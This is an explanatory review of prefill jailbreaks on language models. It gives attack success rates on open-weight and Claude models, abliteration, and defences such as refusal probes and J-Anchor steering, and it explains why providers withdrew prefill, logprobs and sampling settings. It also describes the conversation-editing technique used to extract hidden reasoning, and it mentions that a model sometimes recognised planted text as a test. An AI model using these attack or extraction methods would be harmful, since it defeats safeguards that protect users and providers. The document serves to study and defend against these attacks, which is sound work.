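| Qwen3-Next Thinking | One tailored kind, with reasoning cut short | 83.8 |

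The researchers wrote the tailored prefills without much trial and error, so a determined attacker could probably reach higher rates.

With most of the other reasoning models, a successful attack usually put the harmful material in the reasoning, and the final answer was often a refusal. The study counts these cases as successes, which makes sense for a downloaded model because its user can read the reasoning. A hosted service that hides the reasoning would show only the refusal, so the rates for these models overstate what the same prefill would achieve there.

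The study also measured how prefills affect accuracy, which earlier work on the jailbreak tax had not done. GPT-OSS-120B normally scored 96.2% on a set of competition mathematics problems. Prefills that left its reasoning stage empty lowered that score by 10 to 54 percentage points, while the tailored prefill, which let the model keep reasoning, lowered it by only 4.8 points. Most kinds of prefill lowered Qwen3-Next's score little or not at all. So a prefill does little damage to a model's abilities unless it also stops the model from reasoning.

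Someone who has the weights can also edit them to remove refusals, which is known as abliteration. Given five attempts per request, edited versions of GPT-OSS-120B and the two Qwen3-Next models gave harmful answers to 98.3%, 91.6% and 78.2% of requests, about the same as all the prefills combined. When another model compared the quality of the answers, it rated the prefilled ones higher in 86.9% of cases for GPT-OSS, but the edited models' answers higher in 85.8% and 92.2% of cases for the two Qwen3-Next models. For a downloaded model, then, prefill is mainly an easier alternative to editing. It matters more on hosted services, several of which support it, because their customers cannot edit the weights.

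### Automated judges and the best of many attempts

A success rate based on 115 attempts per request is a poor guide to how often a single attempt works. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, 115 attempts would produce at least one harmful answer for 90% of requests, and five attempts would do so for about 10%. Real attempts on the same request are not independent, but a rate near 100% still doesn't mean that a model complies whenever someone prefills its reply. $\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{best}}$ is more informative because it allows only five attempts, although it still slightly overstates an attacker's success, because an attacker would not know in advance which kind works best.

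More attempts also give the judges more chances to make mistakes. If both judges wrongly accepted 1% of harmless replies, 115 attempts would yield at least one false success for about 69% of requests. The baseline without prefill partly addresses this concern, since it used just as many attempts and several models still looked fairly safe. But the judges may make more mistakes with prefill, because a plain refusal is easier to judge than a reply that starts in the middle of a thought. Struppek and colleagues inspected some replies by hand and found a few errors in both directions, but did not think these affected the overall pattern.

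The researchers did not check whether the harmful answers were correct, which would have required expertise in sensitive fields. They expect most answers to be largely right, because the same models are usually accurate on harmless questions. That is plausible for the models that kept their accuracy under prefill. It is less certain for GPT-OSS with its reasoning left out, although the test requests were mostly general questions that need little reasoning. The study does not cover specialised technical requests, where a wrong step would matter most.

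### Closed models in Anthropic's own tests

Much less is public about closed models. Anthropic reports on prefill in its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models. The *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 reports that an internal test found a quite serious weakness to prefill attacks in an early version of Opus 4, and that targeted changes made the final model only slightly more vulnerable to them than earlier models. The passage gives no success rates for the attacks.

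Anthropic also reported that early versions of Opus 4 often obeyed system prompts telling them to help with serious crimes. After further training, the final model did so very rarely, and usually only when the tester also used an extensive prefill. The tester generally had to insert the prefill at every turn and often had to include expert knowledge that a typical user would lack. An attacker who already has that knowledge gains less from the answer. Anthropic argued that these weaknesses do not undermine its protections against the most dangerous uses, because those protections include safeguards separate from the model.

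An outside test of the same generation gives a more worrying picture. *Any-Depth Alignment* reports that Claude Sonnet 4 refused fewer than 25% of requests from AdvBench, a standard set of harmful instructions, when the reply began with 100 tokens of a harmful answer. The public interface still accepted prefill, which made the test possible. The researchers looked for refusal phrases only in the next 50 tokens, so some of the remaining replies may have changed the subject or refused later. Even so, a model described as "slightly worse than prior models" could still fail to refuse most of the time.

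Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 uses a much broader test. One model acts as investigator and another as judge in about 2,900 sessions based on some 1,450 scenarios. The investigator can change the system prompt, simulate users and tools, and write part of the tested model's output. In this test, Sonnet 5 was somewhat more susceptible to prefill than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, although it resisted misuse better overall. Anthropic calls the regression minor and the absolute rate low.

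The card charts the results as average scores, which cannot be converted into attack success rates. The averages depend on the mix of scenarios, so Anthropic recommends them mainly for comparing models. However, they do not allow a comparison with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released with Claude Fable 5 earlier in June 2026. Anthropic had since changed the investigator model and did not have Mythos 5 available to retest.

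### Testing a feature that customers cannot use

The Sonnet 5 card distinguishes two forms of prefill. In a full-turn prefill, the tester inserts complete replies into the conversation history as though the model had written them. In a partial-turn prefill, the tester writes the start of the last reply and the model completes it. The study of open-weight models used partial-turn prefill, which Anthropic considers the more powerful form. Outside users have generally had no access to it since Claude Opus 4.6, including on Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

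The card's score is for full-turn prefill, in which the customer invents whole earlier replies. Customers can still do this even where the interface rejects an unfinished reply, because programs that call a model usually send the earlier conversation with each request. Outsiders can therefore still try the technique on which Sonnet 5 regressed. A low score on this measure doesn't show that the model would also resist the stronger form of prefill.

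Testing partial-turn prefill is still worthwhile after a provider stops accepting it, but the result means something different. In the toy example, the model that continues harmfully 90% of the time keeps that tendency after the change. An internal test measures the tendency, which would matter again if someone stole the weights, if staff or partners had wider access, or if an ordinary prompt got the model to open its reply in the same way. To estimate how many customers could cause harm today, the company would have to combine the result with the chance that an attacker gets such an opening by some other route.

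Outsiders can no longer repeat the test, so they have to rely on the figures the company chooses to publish. The results can also be hard to interpret if the model recognises the planted text as a test, which Sonnet 5 sometimes did.

### Checking the reply while the model writes it

*Any-Depth Alignment* proposes a defence for shallowly aligned models, which are most likely to refuse at the start of a reply. During safety training, these models learn to refuse directly after the marker tokens that open the assistant's turn. The defence inserts those tokens again in the middle of the reply to prompt a refusal there too.

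In the version that needs no training, the server copies the reply at regular intervals, inserts the markers into the copy and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens there. If these tokens contain a refusal, the server stops the original reply and returns the refusal. Otherwise, it discards the copy and continues the original reply.

The other version skips the extra text and reads the model's hidden state $g$ at the inserted marker. A linear probe, which is a very simple classifier, then estimates the probability that the reply is harmful:

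$$P(\text{harmful}) = \sigma(w \cdot g + b)$$

Here $\sigma$ converts the score to a number between 0 and 1, and the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ are learned from about 30,000 harmful and harmless conversations. Each model needs its own probe, but training the probe doesn't change the model's own weights. Each check takes about 25 milliseconds regardless of the reply's length, while a separate safety classifier that rereads the whole text took up to half a second on a 10,000-token reply.

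The researchers tested models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen, DeepSeek and GPT-OSS families with prefills of up to 2,500 tokens, taken from long harmful answers written by a deliberately misaligned GPT model. The table gives Gemma-2-9B's refusal rates on four sets of harmful requests with a 500-token prefill.

| Defence on Gemma-2-9B | Refusal rate with a 500-token prefill (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0–1.3 |
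| Recovery training, as introduced by Qi and colleagues | 47.0–61.3 |
| Reinserted markers, model writes on | 79.2–93.6 |
| Reinserted markers, linear probe | 99.7–100.0 |

The second row shows the limits of the good results that Qi and colleagues had reported for short prefills. The protection weakened when an attacker supplied far more harmful text than the training examples had contained. Harmless fine-tuning also weakened it. After 50 steps, the recovery-trained Gemma model's refusal rate under a 100-token prefill fell from 90% to 10%. With the linear probe, the rate stayed above 99% after 1,000 steps.

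The test requests were not in the probe's training data, and the probe worked on prefills five times as long as any reply in that data. This is good evidence that it works on unfamiliar text. The other threats in the study were adversarial prompts and fine-tuning, so the study doesn't show how the probe would perform against someone who writes a prefill specifically to defeat it.

The probe wrongly stopped at most 1.8% of Gemma's replies on seven ordinary benchmarks, and 0.4% on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous. Outsiders cannot access Claude Sonnet 4's hidden states, so the researchers could only use the version that generates text. That version raised refusals to more than 95%, even with 500-token prefills.

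### Restoring a fading refusal signal

*J-Anchor* (Yang, Zhao and Li, 2026) intervenes earlier, while the model is still processing the prefill. It tracks two signals with the Jacobian lens, a method for estimating which words a hidden state in the middle of the network will make more likely later. One signal is associated with refusal words such as "sorry" and "cannot", and the other with words such as "illegal" and "dangerous". Both weaken as the prefill gets longer. The refusal signal falls to the level normal for harmless requests, but the harmfulness signal stays above that level. This fits Kwon's finding that a model still registers a request as harmful when a prefill has made it comply.

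The defence reads both signals just before the prefill begins, where the attacker's opening cannot affect them. If either signal is high enough, the defence sets a target for the refusal signal:

$$z^{*} = \rho \, \max(z_{\text{refusal}},\, z_{\text{harm}})$$

Each $z$ measures how many standard deviations a signal lies above its average for harmless requests, and $\rho$ sets the strength of the intervention. At every token of the prefill, the defence raises the refusal signal to the target. With $\rho = 3$, a refusal signal of 2 and a harm signal of 1, the target is 6. If the prefill has reduced the refusal signal to 0.5, the defence adds 5.5. Once the model starts generating its own tokens, the defence acts only when the refusal signal drops below its original value.

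Yang and colleagues set $\rho$ to 2 for one model and 3 for the others. The method therefore raises the refusal signal to at least two or three times its original strength, although they describe it as restoring the signal.

The tests covered four open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, none with more than about 8 billion parameters, with reasoning switched off. Attacks that prefilled a fixed opening succeeded 54.1% to 89.0% of the time without the defence and at most 5.0% of the time with it. When the prefill was 500 tokens of a harmful answer, the defence reduced the success rate from between 81.8% and 94.0% to at most 2.5% on three of the models. On the fourth, Qwen3-8B, the rate was still 11.5% on one set of requests.

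A control experiment supports the explanation for most of the models. When Yang and colleagues made the same kind of correction in random directions, the fixed opening still succeeded on 34.5% to 49.5% of requests to the Llama and Qwen models. On Gemma, random corrections worked almost as well as the real ones, so the result there may come more from disturbing the model in general than from restoring its refusal.

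The method requires no training on prefills, so both kinds in the test were new to it, though the test covered only those two. The defence turns on only when the request itself looks risky, so an attacker who knows this could disguise the request and prefill the reply as before. The study did not test this attack.

Accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems changed by no more than three percentage points. The measured effect on refusals of harmless requests depends heavily on which model classifies the replies. The table shows the share of harmless XSTest requests that each model refused, first according to WildGuard, a safety classifier, and then according to a general-purpose DeepSeek model. It includes the researchers' own tests of both versions of *Any-Depth Alignment*.

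| Model | No defence (%) | Markers, model writes on (%) | Markers, linear probe (%) | J-Anchor (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.6 / 6.8 | 40.8 / 11.6 | 8.4 / 6.8 | 7.6 / 7.2 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 12.0 / 9.2 | 37.6 / 18.8 | 60.4 / 12.8 | 16.0 / 15.6 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 6.0 / 4.4 | 48.0 / 20.4 | 40.8 / 4.8 | 6.4 / 6.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.0 / 2.8 | 25.6 / 12.4 | 21.2 / 3.2 | 5.6 / 5.2 |

J-Anchor refuses far fewer harmless requests than the linear probe on three of the four models according to WildGuard, but slightly more on all four according to the DeepSeek judge. However, the probe lowered Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy in mathematics from 94% to 86% on the easier set and from 92% to 80% on the harder one, perhaps because it stopped some harmless solutions. Yang and colleagues had to train the probe themselves for this model and for Gemma-4, so the original researchers might have obtained a better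 one.

Both defences run in the software around the model. A provider can apply them to every request, but anyone who downloads the weights can leave them out, as *Any-Depth Alignment* acknowledges.

### Training that travels with the weights

For open-weight models, the protection has to be in the weights. *INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a training method designed mainly against abliteration. That attack compares a model's hidden states for harmful and harmless requests, estimates the direction that separates them and removes it from the weights. INSEP trains the model so that the two groups of hidden states overlap along this direction, which leaves the attacker with little to remove. Other parts of the training objective preserve the model's normal refusals and answers.

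One more part deals with prefill. At each step, the method puts a random compliant opening $\pi$ from a pool of 86 before the model's own usual refusal $r$, and trains the model to give the refusal anyway, by minimising

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log P(r \mid x, \pi)\right]$$

This extends the recovery training of Qi and colleagues, but uses short phrases of agreement instead of stretches of a harmful answer.

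Brugere and colleagues trained eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Under prefill attacks, the average harm score fell from 0.339 to 0.036. A classifier rated the replies on a scale from 0 to 1, so the scores are not comparable with the attack success rates in the other studies. The test openings were different from those in training, which suggests that the models had learned more than a list of phrases. But the test openings were short, so the result doesn't show whether the training works against a prefill of 500 tokens, the length at which the earlier recovery training had become less effective.

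The prefill part of the training accounted for some of the improvement. For Qwen2.5-7B, the harm score was 0.101 before training, 0.062 after training without that part and 0.022 with it. The same model lost little usefulness, refusing 6.4% of harmless requests compared with 5.1% before. Its score on a general knowledge test barely changed. A competing method, latent adversarial training, reached a lower average harm score of 0.003 under prefill, but one of the models trained with it refused 86% of harmless requests.

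INSEP does not withstand harmful fine-tuning, which anyone with the weights can carry out. After 100 steps, the smallest Llama model had a harm score of 0.717 with INSEP and 0.727 without it. None of the six competing methods did much better, and Brugere and colleagues left this attack out of their main comparison because it did not distinguish between the defences.

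## What providers expose today and how that changed

Developers can see and control much less of the decoding process in the newest closed models than they could in 2024. The table shows what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google documented for recent models in the second half of 2026. "Sampling settings" are temperature, top-p and, where the company offered it, top-K.

| Company and models | Logprobs | Logit bias | Prefill | Sampling settings |
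|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Claude Sonnet 5.5 (September), Haiku 5.5 (October) | No | No | Rejected | Only default values |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol (September) | No | Unsupported on reasoning models up to GPT-5.5 | No documented option | Only default values |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna (September), GPT-6.1 Terra (October) | Only with reasoning off | Unsupported on reasoning models up to GPT-5.5 | No documented option | Only with reasoning off |
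| Google: Gemini 3.6 Flash (July) and later | Listed for the older interface only | No documented option | Rejected | Ignored at first, then rejected in later generations |

The OpenAI entries mostly follow from one rule in OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*. Reasoning effort controls how much the model reasons before it answers, and customers have to remove temperature, top-p and logprobs from a request unless this setting is "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't have a "none" setting. The guide doesn't mention logit bias, but Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models, lists it as unsupported on every reasoning model up to GPT-5.5.

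It is less clear which parameters GPT-6.2 Astra accepts. OpenAI already uses the model as the example in its chat interface reference, but refers developers to a separate guide for the parameters that reasoning models reject. Google announced that its restrictions on prefill and sampling settings would apply to all future Gemini models, which would include Gemini 4 Argon, released on October 13 (Google, 2026).

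Companies that host open-weight models have generally been more permissive. DeepSeek and Mistral have both offered prefill under the name prefix completion. They have less reason to withhold it, since the weights are public.

### Anthropic's changes, model by model

Anthropic was still extending prefill in January 2025, when it let customers combine prefill with tools. Its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) show that it began withdrawing features about a year later. It applied each restriction to new models and mostly left existing ones unchanged.

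| Date in 2026 | Model | What customers could no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| February 5 | Opus 4.6 | Prefill the last reply |
| April 16 | Opus 4.7 | Change temperature, top-p or top-K |
| June 9 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Turn reasoning off |
| September 1 | Fable 5.1 | Force a tool call; on new accounts, edit earlier messages and keep the model's reasoning |
| September 28 | Sonnet 5.5 | Reuse reasoning produced in an unrelated account |
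| November 9 | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Edit earlier messages and keep the model's reasoning, on any account |

The older models kept their features, so customers lost the remaining features as those models retired. Anthropic retired Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 in June and Opus 4.1 in August, and scheduled Sonnet 4.5, which accepted prefill, to retire on November 30. The company also removed the sampling settings from its Python SDK in August.

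Reports conflict on whether Sonnet 4.6, released twelve days after Opus 4.6, accepted prefill. Anthropic's launch note for the model doesn't mention prefill, but the company's later notes suggest that Sonnet 4.6 already rejected it. Sonnet 5.5 rejects prefill, but Anthropic didn't include this in its launch list of five changes that could break code written for Sonnet 5. Its earlier list of three changes for customers moving from Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5 didn't include prefill either. If both lists are complete, Sonnet 4.6 must already have rejected prefill.

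Anthropic announced the change for its Haiku models, warning that code written for Haiku 4.5 could fail on Haiku 5.5 if it used prefill. It would be odd for Anthropic to leave the same change out of two successive Sonnet lists, so Sonnet 4.6 very probably rejected prefill, although this is an inference from later documentation. Sonnet 4.6 still accepted custom sampling settings.

### Tying reasoning to its conversation

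Claude models usually reason before they answer. The interface returns this reasoning as an encrypted "thinking block", which the customer's program sends back with the next message so that the model can continue from it. In February 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 could show its step-by-step thinking, but from May that year the Claude 4 models returned only a summary by default. Since Opus 4.7, the interface has returned no readable reasoning unless the customer asks for a summary.

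Encryption alone did not keep the reasoning secret. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that a customer could edit the conversation before a thinking block and get Claude to print the reasoning inside it, which the company calls a common technique in distillation campaigns. So the interface now checks that the system prompt, tools and earlier messages are the same as when the model produced the block. If they differ, the request fails unless the customer has chosen to let the model continue without the block.

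The check also affects legitimate programs. Some shorten a long conversation by replacing old messages with a summary, and others change the available tools partway through. Anthropic offers separate features for both and warns that dropping blocks can make the model produce many more tokens.

A second restriction limits which models can read a block. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, that model can read reasoning from Opus 5 and several other models, but not from the Fable or Mythos lines. The company says such limits are meant to keep advanced models' reasoning away from less capable models with weaker safeguards. If a customer switches to a model that can't read a block, the interface drops it and the request still succeeds.

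The third restriction ties each block to the account that produced it, or to linked accounts such as those in the same parent organisation. It covers Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but not Opus 5.5. Anthropic gives two reasons. A block may contain private information that nobody can see in the transcript, so someone who shares the transcript could expose it by accident. The restriction also stops distillers from moving their collected transcripts to new accounts after Anthropic bans the old ones.

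The way Anthropic introduced the conversation check supports its claim that distillation was the main reason. It started with accounts created on or after August 31, 2026, because it saw the most distillation-related abuse among new accounts. Anthropic also says unedited conversations are cheaper and faster to process, but that would have been an equally good reason to start with old accounts. Its claim is also supported by the refusal category it introduced with Fable 5 in June, which covers requests that try to extract the model's reasoning.

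Anthropic presents protection against copying partly as a safety measure, arguing that a model trained on Claude's reasoning could acquire Claude's abilities without its safeguards. The company also has a commercial interest in preventing copies. Either motive would lead to the same restrictions, so the restrictions don't show which matters more to Anthropic.

### OpenAI: logprobs only without reasoning

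OpenAI had already limited the use of logprobs with prompt repetition in 2023 and with logit bias in March 2024. Its reasoning models, starting with o1, are restricted more broadly. Microsoft's list of settings that these models do not support includes temperature, top-p, logprobs, logit bias and two penalties that discourage repetition. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, one developer quotes the error message for logprobs requests, according to which reasoning models do not support them.

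Some access returned with GPT-5.1 in November 2025, because customers could turn that model's reasoning off. According to *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, OpenAI did not advertise the return of logprobs, and developers worked out what was available by testing. One developer obtained the logprob of each chosen token from GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4. GPT-5.1 also returned up to five alternatives per position, the most the developer tried. On the other three models, asking for two or more alternatives caused a server error.

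These errors look more like a fault than a decision to withdraw the feature. The developer who started the thread had been getting logprobs from GPT-5.2 until a few days earlier. OpenAI has specific error messages for customers who request logprobs from a model that doesn't allow them, but these customers received a general message with instructions to retry or contact support. Another developer later obtained 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4, while requests to GPT-5.4 mini still failed. These are informal reports from a handful of users, but they show that a partly available feature can be unreliable.

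In another forum thread, *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models*, a developer reports that GPT-5.4 accepted a custom temperature if the request left out the reasoning setting, but GPT-5.5 did not accept the same request. The developer attributes this to the models' different defaults.

With GPT-6, access to logprobs and sampling settings depends on the model. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records that GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, supports neither logprobs nor custom values for temperature and top-p. GPT-6 Sol followed on September 22 and can run without reasoning, so it falls under the exception in OpenAI's guide. Its successor, GPT-6.1 Sol, came out a week later and always reasons, so a customer who upgraded would have lost both logprobs and the sampling settings.

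### Google's rule for future models

Google moved from discouraging custom sampling settings to disabling them within a few months. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, released in May 2026, it advised customers to remove temperature, top-p and top-K. From July, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite ignored these settings, and Google said future generations would return an error. Google's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.7 Flash* shows that this model, released in August, also ignored the settings. A developer who asks such a model for a temperature of zero still gets a reply and may not notice that the setting had no effect.

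The July change also ended prefill. A request now fails if its last non-empty turn belongs to the model. Google recommends structured outputs for customers who used prefill to produce data in a fixed format, and a system instruction for those who used it to remove introductory phrases.

Some customers became subject to the new rules without choosing a new model, because on October 8 Google began automatically routing requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash to Gemini 3.6 Flash. A program that set a temperature would keep running with that setting ignored, while one that relied on prefill would start to receive errors.

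Google's position on logprobs is less clear. The reference for its enterprise platform still lists settings that return them but doesn't say which models support them. In *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, a post on Google's developer forum, a customer reports that the company's newer interface omits these settings. If the report is right, customers could lose logprobs by switching to that interface, even if they keep using the same model.

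### Why OpenAI might link logprobs to reasoning

OpenAI's changelog and GPT-6 guide give no reason for withholding logprobs while a model reasons. OpenAI is unlikely to be doing this to protect the final layer, because a model uses the same final layer whether or not it reasons first, and anyone trying to recover the layer could turn reasoning off. That explanation would make more sense for GPT-6 Astra, which can't run without reasoning, but OpenAI allows logprobs on other models from the same generation.

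Protecting the reasoning itself is more plausible. Researchers have used logprobs to reconstruct hidden prompts, and someone might try the same with hidden reasoning. Long reasoning would probably be much harder to reconstruct than a short prompt, but a cautious company might still withhold logprobs.

There is also a practical problem with what such logprobs would mean. If $x$ is the request, $r$ a possible course of reasoning and $a$ the answer, the overall probability of the answer is:

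$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(a \mid x, r)$$

An interface that returned logprobs after reasoning would report only $P(a \mid x, r)$, the probability of the answer given the one course of reasoning the model happened to follow. Suppose a model concludes "yes" in half of its attempts and "no" in the other half, and then states its conclusion with a probability of 0.99. The customer would see a logprob of −0.01, which suggests near certainty, for an answer the model reaches only half the time. Turning reasoning off removes the problem, which fits the exception OpenAI makes.

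This can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI applies the same rule to temperature and top-p, which reveal nothing about the reasoning. That suggests OpenAI made a broader decision to fix how its models sample while they reason.

### Quality, watermarks and sampling settings

Google explains its change to sampling in its *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.5 Flash* by saying that the model "manages its own sampling for optimal results", but it doesn't publish measurements to support this. The claim is plausible for models that reason at length, because an unusual setting affects thousands of tokens before the visible answer begins. Anthropic had taken a similar approach earlier. When it relaxed its rules in May 2025, customers using extended reasoning could set top-p only between 0.95 and 1.

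Watermarking may have given Anthropic another reason to make Opus 4.7 reject changes to temperature, top-p and top-K. A text watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that lets software recognise a model's writing. Many methods create the pattern by influencing the random choice of tokens, so they work poorly at low temperatures, which make that choice less random. On November 3, 2026, Anthropic announced that text from Mythos 5, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 carries its watermark. It added that Sonnet 4.6's text might not carry the watermark if the customer had changed any of the three settings. Opus 4.7 needed no such warning because it rejects those changes.

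Fixed sampling settings therefore help to preserve the watermark, but Anthropic may not have fixed them for that purpose. It did so in April, more than four months before it first announced the watermark in its release notes. It may already have been preparing for the watermark, or it may have found later that the fixed settings were useful for it.

Safety may also be a motive, because attacks that changed only the sampling settings brought back many suppressed answers in the open-weight models of 2023. But Anthropic and OpenAI probably don't see these settings as a serious danger, or they would have withdrawn them more widely. Anthropic left custom settings available on Sonnet 4.6 after removing them from Opus 4.7, and OpenAI still appears to allow them when reasoning is off.

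An interface with fewer settings is also easier to maintain, because each setting has to work with every model, reasoning level and output format. The server errors on GPT-5.2 show how such combinations can fail. No company gives this as its reason, but it would help explain why all three removed the settings as they introduced new models.

### Why prefill and forced tool use went

Anthropic gave no reason in its release notes when it dropped prefill. Safety may have contributed to the decision, since the company reported in May 2025 that an early version of Opus 4 was vulnerable to prefill attacks, and it still tests new models against them. But it did not treat the problem as urgent. It later released Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 with prefill enabled, and customers of its newer models can still make up entire earlier replies from the model.

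The dates better fit the explanation that Anthropic dropped prefill because it had a better tool. Structured outputs left beta on January 29, 2026, a week before Opus 4.6 was released without prefill. They handle the most common use of prefill more reliably, and Google also recommends them as a substitute. Anthropic then had less reason to keep a feature that complicated its interface and helped attackers.

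Prefill also fits badly with reasoning. If the customer has already written the start of the answer, the model must either skip its reasoning or reason towards an opening that is already fixed. Opus 4.6 was the first model for which Anthropic recommended adaptive thinking, in which the model decides how much to reason. Compatibility was a reason to simplify the product, but it did not force Anthropic to remove prefill altogether. Customers could still use the model without reasoning, and Anthropic could have allowed prefill in that mode, much as OpenAI does with logprobs.

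The restriction on forced tool use is harder to explain. Forcing a call conflicts with reasoning much as prefill does, because the customer has already decided how the model will respond, but that conflict does not seem to fully explain the restriction. Fable 5 always reasoned, yet Anthropic first listed forced tool use as unsupported with its successor, Fable 5.1. Sonnet 5.5 rejects forced tool use even when the customer turns off the reasoning that comes before a reply. Safety may also have played a part, since forcing a call takes away the model's chance to decline in prose, but Anthropic has not said so in its release notes or in its guide to Opus 5.5. Anthropic now tells customers to describe in the prompt when a tool applies, and offers a strict mode that makes the tool's inputs follow a schema.

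## What users, auditors and evaluators lose when access closes

A developer who moved a question-answering system from GPT-4o to GPT-5 mini lost the logprobs the system had used as a confidence score. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, the developer asked whether OpenAI would bring them back and what other customers used instead. The substitutes vary in quality, and some of the checks that auditors and safety researchers run have no good substitute.

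### Flagging doubtful answers

A confidence score is useful if wrong answers tend to score lower than right ones. The usual measure of this is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. An uninformative score has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1.

In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (2025), Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues tested nine models on 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing examination. They asked each model for the letter of the correct option and a confidence from 0 to 100, and recorded the probability of the letter's token. They had to leave out Claude and Gemini because those models' interfaces did not provide logprobs. The table shows the AUROC of the stated confidence and the token probability for five of the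 models.

| Model | Stated confidence | Token probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.51 | 0.71 |

With GPT-4o, 98% of the answers with a token probability above the best cut-off were correct, compared with 66% of those below it. A clinic could send the answers below the cut-off to a doctor, and identifying them would add almost no cost because the API returns the token probability with the answer.

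A score can rank answers well and still be wrong as a probability. A model is well calibrated if it is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 0.8. To measure this, researchers sort $N$ answers into bins by confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}(b) - \text{confidence}(b)\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$, and ECE is expected calibration error. If a model gives 100 answers a confidence of 0.95 and gets 70 of them right, the error is 0.25. Base models usually have well-calibrated token probabilities, but training them into assistants makes calibration considerably worse, according to *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026). In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), every model tested on two sets of competition mathematics problems had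 an error above 0.3, mainly from overconfidence. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers made the overconfidence worse.

Reasoning can add to the overconfidence. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model reasoned through and answered 200 visual mathematics problems several times, with its earlier attempts still in view. After the first round, the answer's logprob rose almost to zero, meaning near certainty, but accuracy did not improve.

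*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) combined six signals of correctness in a weighted sum. The answer token's logprob received a negative weight in all four reasoning models and a positive one in three of the four models that did not reason. For one model with 8 billion parameters, the weight was +0.129 with reasoning off and −0.176 with it on. This suggests that customers lose less than the medical results imply when OpenAI withholds logprobs from a model that is reasoning. However, a negative weight doesn't prove that the logprob would mislead on its own, since the other five signals may already capture its useful information.

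Users can ask a model how sure it is through any interface, and this may work better on recent models. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied models that grade other models' writing. Hsiao used a prompt to warn the grader that it tended to be overconfident and tell it to argue both sides before deciding. This reduced calibration error from 12.7% to 9.1% for GPT-5.4 and from 9.1% to 3.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The same prompt lowered accuracy by 1.8 percentage points on older models and raised it by 0.7 on newer ones. On GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, stated confidence did better than a logprob method when the grading criterion was subjective. However, the logprob method used a different prompt, which may explain some of the difference.

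Stated confidence is much weaker on mathematics. *When Words Fall Short* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.638 for GPT-5 mini and 0.584 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Stated scores also tend to cluster. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026), Qwen3-32B rated its confidence from 0 to 9 but used only seven of the ten values, mostly 8 or 9. A company could not use such a score to pick out the least certain 5% of its cases for human review.

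Some of the disagreement between studies comes from how they measure logprobs. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept each answer fixed and changed only the text before it. Across five open-weight models and four sets of questions, the token probability had an average AUROC of 0.757 after the prompt that had produced the answer, but 0.568 after the bare question. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702. Commercial interfaces that return logprobs report them for the prompt that produced the answer, so customers get the measurement with the higher AUROC.

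The most reliable substitute is to ask the same question $k$ times and see how much the answers vary. If $f_a$ is the share of samples that give answer $a$, their entropy is:

$$H = -\sum_a f_a \log f_a$$

Ten identical answers have an entropy of 0, a split of nine to one gives 0.33 and an even split between two answers gives 0.69. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors*, this measure had an AUROC of 0.828 to 0.879, with or without reasoning. It can be computed from text alone, and it averages over different chains of reasoning, which a single logprob can't do. But ten samples cost ten times as much as one, and a model that makes the same mistake every time still gets an entropy of 0, as if it were certain. The loss of logprobs therefore matters most for large volumes of simple classification, where one short request used to return both a label and a usable score.

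### Detecting a silent change of model

Customers usually cannot tell whether a provider has altered the model they pay for. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's replies, affecting 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at the worst point. The faults went undetected for weeks, according to *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026).

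Detecting a small change in a model from text alone takes many samples. Suppose an update to the toy model lowers the probability of the refusal opener from 0.99 to 0.90. A customer who samples ten replies from the new version will see ten refusals about 35% of the time, and so miss the change. With access to logprobs, the customer needs only a few requests to see the opener's logprob fall from −0.010 to −0.105.

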